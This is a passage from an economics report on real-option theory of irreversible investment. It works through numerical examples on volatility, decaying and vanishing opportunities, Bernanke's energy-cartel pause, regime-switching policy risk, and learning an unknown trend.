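If investors are averse to risk and the project's trend stays constant as volatility rises, the effect can reverse. McDonald and Siegel note that when a project tends to rise and fall with the stock market, more variance raises the return investors demand, and the heavier discounting can reduce the value of the opportunity. Wong finds that the threshold then falls and later rises as volatility increases. With an interest rate of 4 per cent, a trend of 2 per cent and a premium of 0.28 percentage points for each point of volatility, the figure implied by Sarkar's assumptions about the market, the threshold is 2.00 times cost at zero volatility, because a growing project is worth waiting for. It falls to 1.28 at a volatility of 8 per cent, then climbs to 1.42 at 20 per cent and 1.57 at 30. But *How to analyze the investment–uncertainty relationship in real option models?*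 argues that the part of a project's risk that moves with the market need not grow with its volatility. If the extra volatility is specific to the project, investors can diversify it away, so the premium does not change and the usual result holds.

Volatility can hurt the holder of an opportunity when the project's value is close to a level at which the opportunity is lost for good. Brock, Rothschild and Stiglitz (1982), in *Stochastic Capital Theory I. Comparative Statics*, found that more variance in a tree's growth may raise or lower the tree's value. McDonald and Siegel cite them for the case of an absorbing barrier, a level at which the process stops for good. Ha-Duong and Morel's model has a barrier of this kind. Suppose a project costs $100, is worth $85 and grows by 1 per cent a year, with interest at 4 per cent, and the firm loses the opportunity if the value ever falls to $80. Without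 volatility, the opportunity is worth $5.50. With a volatility of 10 per cent, it is worth $4.00, compared with $13.50 if there were no barrier. The investment threshold still rises with volatility, from 1.33 to 1.69 times cost.

Pindyck concludes that firms will invest less because the threshold is higher, but a more volatile project value may still be more likely to reach that threshold (see the first section). The next table gives figures for a project that costs $100 and is now worth $80, using the 4 per cent rates from the main example.

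| Volatility (σ) | Investment threshold | Chance of investing within ten years | Chance of ever investing | Average wait, if the firm does invest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $142 | 5.1% | 56% | 115 years |
| 20% | $200 | 9.0% | 40% | 46 years |
| 30% | $276 | 9.6% | 29% | 28 years |
| 40% | $373 | 9.2% | 21% | 19 years |

The chance that the firm ever invests falls with each row as volatility rises. The chance that it invests within ten years, the measure closest to Sarkar's, nearly doubles from the first row to the third and then slips back. Among firms that do invest, those with more volatile projects invest much earlier.

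The rise over ten years depends on the project's starting value. If the project is already worth its $100 cost, the chance of investing within ten years falls steadily as volatility increases, from 22 per cent at a volatility of 10 per cent to 19 and then 16 per cent. Cappuccio and Moretto also start with a project worth its cost, but give the firm five years to invest. They find a steady fall when the payout rate is at least as high as the interest rate, and a rise followed by a fall when it is lower. With the trend at zero, however, a payout rate below the interest rate implies that investors accept less than the riskless return. Wong instead measures the expected wait before investment. In the risk-averse example above, this wait is 35 years without volatility, 15 years at a volatility of 8 per cent and 34 years at 15 per cent for a project now worth its cost.

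## Opportunities that grow, decay or vanish

The main example in the previous section had no trend, so volatility was the firm's only reason to wait. Now suppose the project's value grows at a steady rate α with no volatility, and the firm discounts at a rate ρ. The firm may still do better to wait, even though it can calculate what the project will be worth on any future date.

A firm that waits another year forgoes the project's income. Income and growth together must equal ρ, so the income is (ρ − α)V. The firm also keeps its money for a year longer, which saves ρI. It should wait as long as the saving exceeds the lost income, and invest when the two are equal:

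V* = ρI/(ρ − α)

The quadratic in the previous section gives the same threshold when σ is zero. With ρ at 4 per cent, α at 2 per cent and a cost of $100, the threshold is a project value of $200. At that value, a year's delay costs $4 of income and saves $4 of interest. At $150, it costs only $3 and still saves $4, so the firm should wait even though the NPV is already $50. As α approaches ρ, the threshold rises without limit.

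A volatility of 20 per cent with no trend also gave a threshold of twice the cost. β is 2 in both cases, so the opportunity has the same value too, $25 when the project is worth $100. But that value comes from different sources. The growing project is certain to be worth $200 in 34.7 years, so a firm that signed a binding contract today to build on that date would still have an opportunity worth $25. For the volatile project, a contract to build on any future date would be worth nothing, because the project's expected value on that date is $100, the same as its cost. The $25 comes entirely from the firm's freedom not to build, and there is a 50 per cent chance that the project never reaches $200. The quasi-option value is therefore zero for the growing project, because the firm learns nothing by waiting, and accounts for the whole value of waiting for the volatile one.

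The two motives can also add up. With a 2 per cent trend and 20 per cent volatility, the threshold is 3.41 times cost.

Delay alone does not show that a firm is worried about uncertainty. Lange and Teulings (2021), in *Irreversible investment under predictable growth*, consider the owner of an empty plot in Manhattan in the 1980s, who can build six storeys or twenty. Rents justify the small building but not yet the large one, which would lose money for some years. Analysts expect rents to keep rising, and the owner could not easily convert the small building into a tall one, so she would come to regret building it and may do best to leave the plot empty.

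In Lange and Teulings's model, rents grow unusually fast for a time, and growth then fades to its normal rate. While growth is fast enough, a landowner should not build, however high rents already are, even if she can predict them perfectly. Adding uncertainty lowers the growth rate needed to stop construction. The result depends on her being free to choose the size of the building. If the size is fixed, high enough rents always justify building, as in the standard theory. Other economists blame regulation for the empty land near booming cities. The model doesn't rule that out, but it shows that owners could have a good reason to wait even without regulation.

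### When the value decays

Many opportunities get worse with time. McDonald and Siegel give the example of a firm that enters a market ahead of its rivals, who need time to gear up and will eventually compete its profits away. They model this as a negative trend. If there is no volatility, the decision is then simple: the firm invests today if the project is worth more than its cost, and otherwise never. (The formula above applies only when α is positive.)

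Volatility can still make a decaying project worth waiting for, but the benefit of waiting is small. The next table uses a variance of 0.02 (a volatility of about 14 per cent) and an interest rate of 2 per cent.

| Trend (α) | Yearly income, as a share of project value | Investment threshold (multiple of cost) | Value of the opportunity when V = I = $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 2.00 | $25.00 |
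| −5% | 7% | 1.19 | $6.30 |
| −25% | 27% | 1.04 | $1.40 |

(McDonald and Siegel print 1.20 in the second row, but their formula gives 1.19.) The second column shows why the figure falls. Investors would pay $100 for an asset that loses 5 per cent of its value a year only if it also produced income of $7, and a firm that waits goes without that income.

Volatility raises the investment threshold even for a decaying project. If the project's value falls by 25 per cent a year but the variance is 0.10 (a volatility of about 32 per cent), the firm should wait until the project is worth 1.20 times its cost. McDonald and Siegel point out that this 20 per cent premium is large for a project losing a quarter of its value every year.

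### When the opportunity can vanish

An opportunity can also end suddenly, since a rival may launch a better product or a government may withdraw a licence. McDonald and Siegel suppose that in any short time dt, the project's value has a probability λ dt of dropping to zero and staying there. With λ at 10 per cent a year, the opportunity lasts ten years on average, but one that has already survived nine years is no more likely to end in the next year than a new one.

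The holder now expects to lose F, the value of the opportunity, with probability λ dt. The Bellman equation becomes

ρF dt = E[dF] − λF dt

where E[dF] is the expected change if the opportunity survives. Moving the last term to the left gives

(ρ + λ)F dt = E[dF]

This is the old equation with ρ + λ in place of ρ, so the old solution still holds with a higher discount rate. The rate is higher because a payoff t years away is now discounted twice, by e^(−ρt) for the delay and by e^(−λt) because the opportunity may not last that long.

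In the main example, ρ is 4 per cent, volatility is 20 per cent and there is no trend while the opportunity survives. A λ of 10 per cent changes the quadratic to β(β − 1) = 7, which gives a β of 3.19 and a threshold of 1.46 times cost.

| Chance of loss per year (λ) | Average life of the opportunity | Investment threshold (multiple of cost) | Value of the opportunity when V = I = $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
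| 0% | unlimited | 2.00 | $25.00 |
| 5% | 20 years | 1.60 | $17.00 |
| 10% | 10 years | 1.46 | $13.70 |
| 20% | 5 years | 1.33 | $10.50 |

The danger of sudden loss thus lowers the threshold while volatility raises it, although people would call both uncertainty. At a λ of 10 per cent, raising volatility from 20 to 30 per cent lifts the threshold from 1.46 to 1.75. Without the danger, the same increase would lift it from 2.00 to 2.76.

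The same danger lowers the threshold even more for a firm that is waiting for predictable growth. For the project that grows by 2 per cent a year without volatility, a λ of 10 per cent cuts the threshold from 2.00 to 1.17. The project takes 35 years to double in value, and the opportunity has only a 3 per cent chance of lasting that long, whereas a volatile project might double much sooner.

These thresholds give V as a multiple of the cost, and V may itself depend on the danger. Suppose a rival may take the last licence, which puts the right to invest at risk but not a finished project. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, a trendless income is worth 25 times its yearly amount. The risk lowers the yearly project income at which the firm invests from $8 to $5.80.

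But McDonald and Siegel note that a rival's better product could also ruin the firm after it has launched its own. The income is then worth only about seven times its yearly amount, because it too may stop at any time. The threshold is still 1.46 times cost, but the project has to earn about $20 a year to reach it. So the firm accepts a smaller premium over cost but needs a far higher income before it commits. More danger lowers the threshold in either case. It also leads the firm to invest sooner if the danger threatens only those who have not yet committed.

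### Why the risk of ruin makes a share option more valuable

Merton (1976), in *Option Pricing When Underlying Stock Returns Are Discontinuous*, seems to contradict this. He also considers an asset that may suddenly become worthless, in his case a company's shares, and also finds that λ is added to the interest rate. Yet he concludes that a call option is worth more on a share that could become worthless than on one that could not.

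A risk of ruin can make a call option more valuable if the share price stays the same, as a one-year example with an interest rate of zero shows. A share costs $100 today and pays no dividend, and the option gives its holder the right to buy the share next year for $80. If the share is certain to still be worth $100, the option is worth $20. If there is instead a 10 per cent chance that the share becomes worthless, investors will pay $100 today only if it will be worth about $111 when the company survives, since 90 per cent of $111 is $100. The option then has a 90 per cent chance of bringing $31, so it is worth $28. Its holder benefits from the extra growth but doesn't lose $100 if the company fails.

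Suppose a firm can pay $80 next year for a project worth $100. A 10 per cent chance that the project vanishes before then lowers the value of the opportunity from $20 to $18, because the project would still be worth only $100 if it survived.

The difference comes from what each model holds constant. Merton fixes the share's price and total expected return, so the share must grow faster by λ while the company survives. McDonald and Siegel fix the project's growth while it survives. If a finished project can also be ruined, its owner needs compensation for that risk and receives it as extra income, which raises the income in the example above from 4 to 14 per cent of the project's value a year. A firm that is still waiting to invest receives none of this income.

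This assumption has a large effect on the results. If the project in the main example kept its 4 per cent payout rate and grew by 10 per cent a year to make up for a 10 per cent yearly chance of ruin, the threshold would rise from 2.00 to 4.16 times cost, and the opportunity would be worth $48 instead of $25. How a risk of collapse affects waiting therefore depends on whether the person who waits is compensated for it, as the holder of a traded share option is but the holder of an undeveloped product usually is not.

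### When only the date is uncertain

A higher λ brings the end of the opportunity closer as well as making it harder to predict. The opportunity lasts 20 years on average when λ is 5 per cent, and 10 years when it is 10 per cent. To isolate the effect of uncertainty, one would have to spread out the possible dates while keeping their average the same. Gutiérrez Arnaiz and Ruiz-Aliseda do this in *Real Options with Unknown-Date Events* for an event that damages a project without destroying it.

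In their model, a monopolist can launch a product at any time for a fixed cost. The profit available in the market grows at a constant rate until some unknown date, such as when a substitute appears, and then declines at the same rate forever. The firm can tell when the peak arrives. In their numerical example, the launch costs $7,000, profit starts at $625 a year, the growth rate and interest rate are both 5 per cent, and the peak comes after two years on average.

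If profit peaked today, the product would be worth $6,250, less than its cost, so a firm that sees an early peak before it has launched stays out for good. If profit is still growing, the firm has to weigh the income it loses by waiting against the risk of launching just before the peak. That risk depends on the hazard rate, the chance per year that the peak comes, given that it has not come yet. Gutiérrez Arnaiz and Ruiz-Aliseda assume that the hazard rate never rises with time, so a market that has kept growing is at least as safe as before.

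The firm should launch when the profit it loses by waiting equals the interest it saves plus the hazard rate times the loss from an immediate peak. With a standard deviation of 2.2 years in the date of the peak, this happens after about seven months, when profit would be $644 a year. Waiting then saves $350 a year in interest, and the other $294 is the hazard rate of 52 per cent times a loss of $563. This is Bernanke's rule again, with the hazard rate as the probability of bad news.

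The next table spreads out the date while keeping its average at two years. (The paper's own tables show different figures, but these are what its formulas give.)

| Standard deviation of the peak date | Planned launch, if profit is still growing | Chance that the firm ever launches | Value of the opportunity | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 years | 7.1 months | 70% | $567 | $67 |
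| 2.8 years | 7.4 months | 58% | $664 | $164 |
| 6.3 years | 6.3 months | 27% | $985 | $485 |

Launching immediately would be worth $500 in every row. As uncertainty increases, the value of waiting rises steadily, but the planned launch date becomes slightly later and then earlier. Gutiérrez Arnaiz and Ruiz-Aliseda prove that a wider spread makes the launch earlier if and only if it lowers the hazard rate at the original planned launch date.

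A wider spread can do that because it makes both very early and very late peaks more likely. A few months without a peak rule out the early dates, and most of the remaining dates are far away. At 7.4 months, the hazard rate is 53 per cent a year in the second row and 45 per cent in the third. The peak is therefore less likely to come in the next month, so the firm need not wait as long. The firm also launches much less often in the third row, because the peak usually comes before it has had time to act.

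They also show that greater uncertainty about the date of the peak can make the opportunity less valuable, although it doesn't in these figures. If the peak comes the day before the planned launch, the firm stays out and loses nothing, but if it comes the day after, the firm has just paid $7,000 for a product worth about $560 less. The firm is therefore worse off when greater uncertainty moves enough probability from just before the launch to just after it. Under geometric Brownian motion the firm can watch the value rise to the threshold before it commits, but here the peak can come the day after even the best launch date.

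## A change that may or may not last: Bernanke's energy cartel

In the last example, a market that had passed its peak was certain to keep declining. Often, though, people can see that something has changed but not whether the change will last. In Bernanke's main example, oil exporters form a cartel. Importers notice the higher price at once, but the cartel might collapse within a year or survive for decades.

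Bernanke's model economy imports energy and receives a fixed amount of investible resources every year. These stand for whatever is scarce, such as a small firm's credit line or a country's labour and land. People can turn each unit into one of two machines but cannot turn it back. An energy-using machine earns a lot when energy is cheap and little while the cartel is in force. An energy-saving machine earns a middling amount either way. Neither machine wears out, and unused resources earn nothing.

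Leaving resources idle is sometimes the best choice in this economy, even though people don't mind risk and both machines always earn something.

The cartel has some probability p of surviving into the next year. People raise their estimate of p each year it survives, and that estimate approaches 1 if the cartel lasts long enough. If the cartel fails, everyone expects it to be gone for good.

### Why idle resources can be worth more than a machine

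Suppose an energy-saving machine earns $10 a year, and an energy-using machine earns $20 without the cartel and $2 with it. The discount factor is 0.9, so a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, and $10 a year forever, starting now, is worth $100. The cartel has an even chance of surviving into next year, and if it does, everyone will know that it is permanent.

An energy-saving machine built today is worth $100. An energy-using machine earns $2 this year and will be worth $200 next year if the cartel has collapsed, or $20 if it has survived. It is worth $101 today. Someone who keeps the resources can build the right machine next year, worth $200 if the cartel has collapsed and $100 if it has survived. Waiting is the best choice because that option is worth $135 today.

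The general conditions follow from Bernanke's rule that an investor should wait when the expected cost of a mistake exceeds the cost of delay. Call the discount factor b and the yearly earnings of the energy-saving machine s. The energy-using machine earns e₀ without the cartel and e₁ with it. Waiting is better than building an energy-saving machine if

s < (1 − p) × b(e₀ − s)/(1 − b)

The left side is the year's income that a person gives up by waiting. On the right, 1 − p is the probability that the cartel collapses. The owner of an energy-saving machine would then earn e₀ − s less than the owner of the other kind in every later year. Waiting is better than building an energy-using machine if

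e₁ < p × b(s − e₁)/(1 − b)

In this example, the cartel's survival is bad news for the owners of one kind of machine, and its collapse is bad news for the owners of another.

With b at 0.9 and p at one half, the conditions for nobody to invest reduce to s < 0.82e₀ and e₁ < 0.82s. These depend on the ratios between the earnings, not their level. With earnings of $9, $10 and $11, people would build energy-saving machines at once. Bernanke points out that multiplying the lowest figure by 10, the middle one by 100 and the highest by 1,000 could stop investment altogether, even though every machine would earn far more.

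Bernanke presents the two conditions as enough to guarantee a pause, but the one for energy-using machines does not always guarantee one. It assumes that if the cartel survives another year, the owner of such a machine will regret building it by the largest possible amount. The proof in his doctoral thesis, *Long-term Commitments, Dynamic Optimization, and the Business Cycle* (1979), makes the same assumption. The assumption is correct if one more year of survival proves the cartel permanent, as in the example above. Otherwise the cartel may still collapse later and make the machine valuable, so the owner has less to regret.

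The model also assumes that resources are scarce. If people could get as much as they wanted, building one machine would not stop them from building the other later, and irreversibility would not affect their decision. A market in used machines makes no difference, for the same reason as with Pindyck's steel plant.

### The pause and the burst

In Bernanke's example, if the cartel survives, people at first expect it to fail and go on building energy-using machines. Later they become unsure and build nothing. Finally they accept that it will last and turn all the resources they have saved into energy-saving machines.

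Bernanke draws this path without giving figures, but the earnings used above can illustrate it. Suppose people start out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that the cartel is permanent. If it is not, it has a 30 per cent chance of collapsing each year. Each year the cartel survives, people think it more likely to be permanent. The table gives the value of one unit of resources under each choice.

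| Year of the cartel | Chance that it is permanent | Energy-using machine | Energy-saving machine | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $138 | $100 | $136 |
| 3 | 18% | $127 | $100 | $126 |
| 4 | 24% | $119 | $100 | $121 |
| 8 | 57% | $76 | $100 | $101 |
| 9 | 66% | $65 | $100 | $99 |

People build energy-using machines for three years, then build nothing for five. In the ninth year they invest six years' worth of resources at once in energy-saving machines. If the cartel collapses during the pause, investment also surges, but in energy-using machines.

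The price of energy and the earnings of both machines stay the same throughout these nine years. Only people's beliefs change, so that year's prices cannot explain the slump in investment. Bernanke thought that such uncertainty, about the oil cartel OPEC but also about domestic policy and new technology, was a major reason for weak investment after 1973, but he did not test this. In his model the pause is efficient, since a planner with the same beliefs would also choose it.

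### Uncertainty that will not shrink soon

Bernanke remarks that uncertainty has no effect on the decision to invest if people don't expect it to shrink soon. This goes further than the OECD chapter's point, which covers only uncertainty that time will not reduce at all.

In a variant of the case where the cartel has an even chance of being permanent, the answer comes only after several years, and the cartel stays in force until then.

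| Years until the answer | Energy-using machine | Energy-saving machine | Waiting for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $101 | $100 | $135 |
| 2 | $93 | $100 | $122 |
| 3 | $86 | $100 | $109 |
| 4 | $79 | $100 | $98 |

If it will take four years to find out whether the cartel will last, people should build energy-saving machines now, even though they are exactly as unsure about its future as they would be if it took one year.

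The same thing happens when the evidence comes in gradually. In the nine-year example, a cartel that was not permanent had a 30 per cent chance of collapsing each year. If that chance were only 10 per cent, a year of survival would be weak evidence that the cartel was permanent, and people would build one kind of machine or the other straight away, whatever they believed at the start.

In the extreme case, people learn nothing from the cartel's survival. Suppose it has an even chance of collapsing every year, however long it has lasted. Its future is always uncertain, but an energy-using machine is worth $167 and waiting is worth $164. Someone who found it best to wait this year would also wait next year, and every year until the cartel collapsed. They would then build an energy-using machine, so they might as well build it now and earn $2 a year in the meantime. Bernanke notes that the exact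 condition for a pause depends on how fast p changes, and leaves the reader to work it out.

This is consistent with McDonald and Siegel's model, in which uncertainty never ends but the firm still has a reason to wait, because it gets news all the time. Each movement in the project's value permanently changes what the firm expects, so the firm always learns something useful by waiting a year. The value of waiting depends on how much people will learn during the wait, and they may learn very little even when the future is very uncertain.

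### When the odds themselves may have changed

Everyone in the cartel example knows that the cartel exists. In another part of his thesis, Bernanke considers investors who can't directly observe that the world has changed. Each year brings a good or bad return, and the odds occasionally change. Investors must work out from the returns whether this has happened.

After many ordinary years, one more observation hardly affects investors' beliefs. A run of unusual results makes them suspect that the odds have changed. If the odds have changed, the long earlier record is no longer a guide and the next few observations become much more informative, so investors have more reason to wait for them. Bernanke suggests that this could cause investment to collapse even when average returns are no worse.

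Bernanke calls most of this discussion heuristic, but he works through one example with a good state and two equally bad ones. The odds may have changed in the first period, and the investor is less sure of the new odds than of the old. The chance of a good return is the same under both, but the investor should still commit less the more likely it is that a change has occurred. The investor should also commit less if one of the bad states is more typical of the new odds than the other, because seeing that state would help reveal whether the odds had changed.

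Bernanke's 1983 article develops the idea in an environment where, according to its abstract, the "stochastic structure" itself changes at random. Stokey's *Wait-and-See* (2013) describes an example from the article in which every switch to new odds causes at least one period without any investment.

These results concern a change that may have happened and, if so, would last for some time. In the thesis example, the odds can change in only one period. If the odds changed every year, investors would not necessarily wait even longer, because what they learned by waiting would soon be out of date.

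### A widget price that keeps switching

A variation on the widget factory example, constructed for this report, separates how often the price changes from how much it changes. The factory still costs $800, and the widget price will still go from $100 to either $150 or $50 next year. In the original example, the new price lasted forever. Here, it switches to the other level in each later year with probability h, the switching rate. The firm knows h, and the interest rate is still 10 per cent.

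The price in any future year is still equally likely to be $150 or $50 as seen from today, so building now has an NPV of $300 whatever h is. But next year's price says less about later prices when h is higher. If h is 10 per cent and the price rises to $150, its expected level is $140 a year later and only $105 ten years later. Next year the factory will be worth

1,100 ± 55/(0.1 + 2h)

with a plus sign if the price is high and a minus sign if it is low. A firm that has waited builds at once if the price is high. If the price is low, it does best to keep waiting for a rise, and its opportunity is then worth

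h × (high-state NPV)/(0.1 + h)

The high-state NPV is the value of the factory at a price of $150, minus its cost. If h is 10 per cent, for example, that NPV is $483 and the opportunity in the low state is worth $242. Their average, discounted by one year, is about $330, so waiting is worth about $30 more than building now.

| Switching rate (h) | Average life of a price | Value of the factory next year | Loss from having built before a fall | Gain from waiting |
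|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unlimited | $1,650 or $550 | $250 | $86 |
| 5% | 20 years | $1,375 or $825 | $167 | $48 |
| 10% | 10 years | $1,283 or $917 | $125 | $30 |
| 20% | 5 years | $1,210 or $990 | $83 | $11 |
| 50% | 2 years | $1,150 or $1,050 | $42 | −$8 |

The loss column explains the pattern. While the price is $50, the owner of a factory earns $50 a year, but a firm that has not yet built saves $72.73 by paying a year later. Having built too early therefore costs $22.73 for every year the low price lasts. If the low price lasts forever, this adds up to $250 in next year's money, and if it lasts two years on average, to only $42. The cost of delay is $27.27 in every row, so

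gain from waiting = 11.36/(0.1 + h) − 27.27

This falls to zero when h is about 32 per cent, which means prices change roughly once every three years. If they change more often than that, the firm should build today.

The factory's value varies least in the last row, because high and low prices cancel out over its life. Someone who measured only the price would probably call that row the most volatile, since the price there jumps by $100 in half of all years, while in the first row it never moves again after next year. So an environment can become more changeable while σ, the volatility of the project's value, falls.

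Frequent switching doesn't always encourage investment. If the factory cost $1,250, it would be worth building only at a price of $150, and only if that price was likely to last. Once h rises above about 13 per cent, the firm should never build, because the NPV is negative even at $150 and waiting has no value.

The example also assumes that h never changes and that the firm knows its value, but in Bernanke's model people are trying to find out whether the new state will last. A firm that could not tell whether a $50 price was permanent or would last two years might learn a lot by watching it, and so might have more reason to wait than any row of the table suggests.

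### When volatility itself switches

Economists have also added regimes to models in which a project's value fluctuates continuously. In *Real Options with Priced Regime-Switching Risk* (2009), Driffill, Kenc and Sola let a project's income shift abruptly with the business cycle or economic policy, on top of its ordinary fluctuations. Investors may demand a premium for bearing the risk of these shifts. In a 2013 article, Driffill and colleagues found that this risk delays the expected date of investment.

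A simpler version without risk premiums shows how the switching rate affects the investment thresholds. Suppose volatility alternates between 10 and 30 per cent, there is no trend, the interest rate is 4 per cent, and the firm always knows which regime it is in. The firm then has two thresholds, one for each regime, given here as multiples of cost.

| Switching rate (h) | Threshold in the calm regime | Threshold in the turbulent regime |
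|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1.42 | 2.76 |
| 10% | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| extremely high | 2.16 | 2.16 |

If the regimes rarely change, each threshold is the same as if its regime were permanent. More frequent switching raises the threshold in calm times, since turbulence may return soon, and lowers it in turbulent times. When the regimes switch extremely fast, the switching amounts to ordinary volatility, and the firm can treat the project as having a constant variance halfway between those of the two regimes.

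A switch from turbulence to calm can itself set off investment. With h at 10 per cent, a firm whose project is worth twice its cost should wait in turbulent times and invest as soon as calm returns. If many firms are in this position, they will invest together, as in the burst of investment Bernanke describes.

### Governments that change their minds

Policy often causes regime changes, and its effect on the timing of investment depends on whom a change would hurt. In *The Effects of Regime-Switching Uncertainty on Irreversible Investment Decisions*, Pattillo (1996) considers Ghana, which began to liberalise its economy in 1983. Entrepreneurs remembered an earlier attempt that had ended in a coup and doubted that the new one would last. In her model, business conditions for an exporter improve by 10 per cent a year on average until the reform collapses, and then worsen by 6 per cent a year.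 The collapse is permanent and comes after four years on average in her main case.

A firm that takes this danger into account demands a higher current return before buying a machine than a firm that ignores it. The sooner the firm expects the collapse, the higher the return it demands. If the collapse is likely to come very soon, current good conditions hardly encourage investment, and the firm also becomes more sensitive to ordinary volatility.

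A higher switching rate discourages investment here, whereas it encouraged the widget firm to build. Pattillo's bad regime never ends, so a higher rate only brings it closer, while in the widget example a higher rate also brings the recovery closer. Pattillo's comparison also mixes two effects, because the firm that expects a collapse faces both more uncertainty and worse average prospects than the firm that ignores it. Even a firm that knew the exact date of the collapse would become reluctant to buy machines as the date approached.

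Hassett and Metcalf (1994), in *Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy*, reach the opposite conclusion about tax rates, which tend to stay the same for years and then change by a large amount. They find that this kind of uncertainty speeds up investment, while uncertainty about prices slows it down. As Pattillo describes their model, the policy is an investment tax credit that switches between a low and a high level. A firm that can claim the high credit today may be unable to claim it tomorrow, but it keeps the credit on anything it has already bought. As with the risk of losing a licence, only firms that have not yet invested face this risk.

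A firm facing the low credit has the opposite incentive. Suppose the widget price is certain to stay at $100 and the government sometimes refunds $80 of the factory's cost. The firm should build at once if the refund is available. If it isn't, building now is still worth $300, and waiting is better only if the chance of a refund appearing each year is above 37.5 per cent. More frequent switching thus gives this firm more reason to wait. The firm needs the refund only when it builds, so it doesn't matter how long the refund lasts, whereas a high widget price is valuable only if it persists. In Hassett and Metcalf's model, the incentive to invest while the credit is high evidently outweighs the incentive to wait while it is low.

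Stokey studies a single tax reform whose content is unknown. Her firm receives a steady flow of projects, such as sites for new shops, and can store them. It chooses how much to invest in each one and can't change the amount later. The lower the future tax rate, the larger the shop worth building. Stokey proves that if the firm knows the date of the reform but not the new rate, it always stops investing for some time beforehand. In her numerical example, the tax rate is 20 per cent and will become either 22 or 42 per cent in six months, with nearly equal odds. The firm invests nothing for the whole six months and then builds on the stored sites, investing more in each one if the new rate is 22 per cent.

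She then makes the date random too. If the reform is likely to come soon enough, the firm still accumulates sites and cash while it waits. If the chance per year is very low, the firm accumulates neither and invests almost as though no reform were expected. The tax rate after the reform is equally uncertain in both cases. This result makes Bernanke's remark about slow-moving uncertainty precise.

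Stokey assumes that rivals cannot take the firm's sites. If several firms could build on the same site, each would rush to be first instead of waiting for the reform. She therefore expects policy uncertainty to delay investment most in industries where firms sell distinctive products and have less to fear from rivals. In support, she cites a study of many countries by Julio and Yook, which found that firms invest substantially less in election years.

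## A project whose trend has to be learned

Bernanke's importers could see that there was a cartel, but nobody can see a trend directly. A builder may know what a finished house would sell for today without knowing whether prices in the area are trending upward. Past prices are evidence, but random fluctuations obscure the trend.

Décamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve (2005), in *Investment timing under incomplete information*, study this problem. The project's value V moves as in McDonald and Siegel's model, and the investor sees V at every moment but doesn't know its trend α. In the simplest version, which most later papers use, the trend is either high (αH) or low (αL) and never changes. Her belief p is the probability she gives to the high trend.

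### Reading the trend from the path

At any moment the investor expects the project to grow at the rate m = pαH + (1 − p)αL, the average of the two trends weighted by her belief. If the value grows faster than that, she becomes more confident that the trend is high, and if it grows more slowly, less confident. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

dp = p(1 − p) × (αH − αL)/σ² × (dV/V − m dt)

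The first factor is largest when the investor thinks the two trends are equally likely, and close to zero when she is almost sure which one the project has. The middle factor increases with the gap between the trends and decreases with the project's volatility. The last bracket is the surprise, the difference between actual and expected growth.

For example, suppose the trend is either zero or 4 per cent a year and the investor starts at even odds. A surprise of one percentage point moves her belief by a quarter of a percentage point if volatility is 20 per cent, and by a full point if it is 10 per cent. Surprises are larger when volatility is high, but this offsets only part of the difference.

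Learning about trends is slow. If the trend really is 4 per cent and volatility (σ) is 20 per cent, the investor needs 147 years on average to become 95 per cent sure of the trend. She needs 37 years if volatility is 10 per cent, and nine if it is 5 per cent. In this model, a higher σ therefore makes the project's value fluctuate more and its trend harder to learn.

### A threshold that depends on belief

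Décamps and colleagues found that the investor should still wait for V to reach a threshold, but that the threshold depends on her belief. It never falls as she becomes more optimistic, because an optimist expects more growth and so has more reason to wait. According to the working-paper version, *Investment Timing under Incomplete Information* (2003), this makes the best strategy path-dependent. The investor can't decide from the current value alone, because her belief depends on how the project reached that value.

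The thresholds usually require a computer. *An Irreversible Investment Problem with Incomplete Information about Profitability* (Gierens and Neumann, 2025) gives a formula for the belief that shows when they don't. The belief generally depends on how far the value has moved and how long that took, but if the two trends add up to σ², the time doesn't matter. The example above meets this condition at a volatility of 20 per cent, because 0 + 0.04 = 0.2². The odds on the high trend are then proportional to V. If the project goes from $100 to $150, the odds go from 1:1 to 3:2 and the belief from 50 to 60 per cent.

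The next table uses this example with an interest rate of 6 per cent. The last column is for an investor who is certain of the trend, which equals the average the learning investor expects.

| Belief that the trend is 4% | Average trend | Threshold if the trend is unknown (multiple of cost) | Threshold if the average trend is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 25% | 1% | 1.95 | 2.00 |
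| 50% | 2% | 2.25 | 2.37 |
| 75% | 3% | 2.81 | 3.00 |
| 100% | 4% | 4.30 | 4.30 |

### Does an unknown trend help the investor, and does it delay her?

Décamps and colleagues made two stronger claims based on the comparison in the last two columns. They claimed that an investor always does at least as well with an uncertain trend as with a known trend equal to the average, and that uncertainty about the trend always delays investment.

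Both hold in the example if the project costs $100, is now worth $100 and the investor starts with even odds on a high trend. An investor who is certain of a 2 per cent trend has an opportunity worth $30.74 and commits when the project's value reaches $237. The learning investor's opportunity is worth $31.94. As the project's value rises, she becomes more optimistic and her threshold rises, so she doesn't commit until the project is worth $276. By then she thinks there is a 73 per cent chance that the trend is high. If the value doesn't rise, she has less reason to expect growth and will commit at a lower value.

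*Comment on Investment Timing Under Incomplete Information* (Klein, 2009) solves a version of the problem exactly and gives a numerical example in which both claims fail. They also fail in the example here, whose figures are not Klein's, if the project is already worth $230 when the investor is at even odds. She should then invest at once, for a gain of $130. An investor certain that the trend is 2 per cent should wait until the project is worth $236.60, and her opportunity is worth $130.07. Not knowing the trend therefore lowers the value of the opportunity by 7 cents and leads to earlier investment.

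Klein attributes such results to two separate effects, uncertainty itself and learning. The claims of Décamps and colleagues hold only if learning has the larger effect. In the example, uncertainty itself hurts the investor because, over a short climb, she loses more from a low trend than she gains from a high one. A dollar payable when the project's value rises from $230 to $236.60 is worth 95.2 cents today if the trend is 2 per cent. It is worth 96.4 cents if the trend is 4 per cent and 93.7 cents if it is zero, an average of 95.0 cents. Learning could make up for this, but she learns almost nothing over so short a climb. She learns much more over the climb from $100 to $276.

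If volatility is close to zero, learning has the larger effect even when the project is worth $150, the value at which an investor certain of the average trend would commit. An investor who sees even odds of a zero or 4 per cent trend could also invest then and gain $50, but she will learn the trend almost immediately if she waits. If it is zero, she invests and gains $50. If it is 4 per cent, she waits until the project is worth $300, and the gain from investing then is worth $70.70 today. Waiting to learn the trend is therefore worth about $60 on average, so uncertainty about the trend makes the opportunity more valuable to her and also delays her investment.

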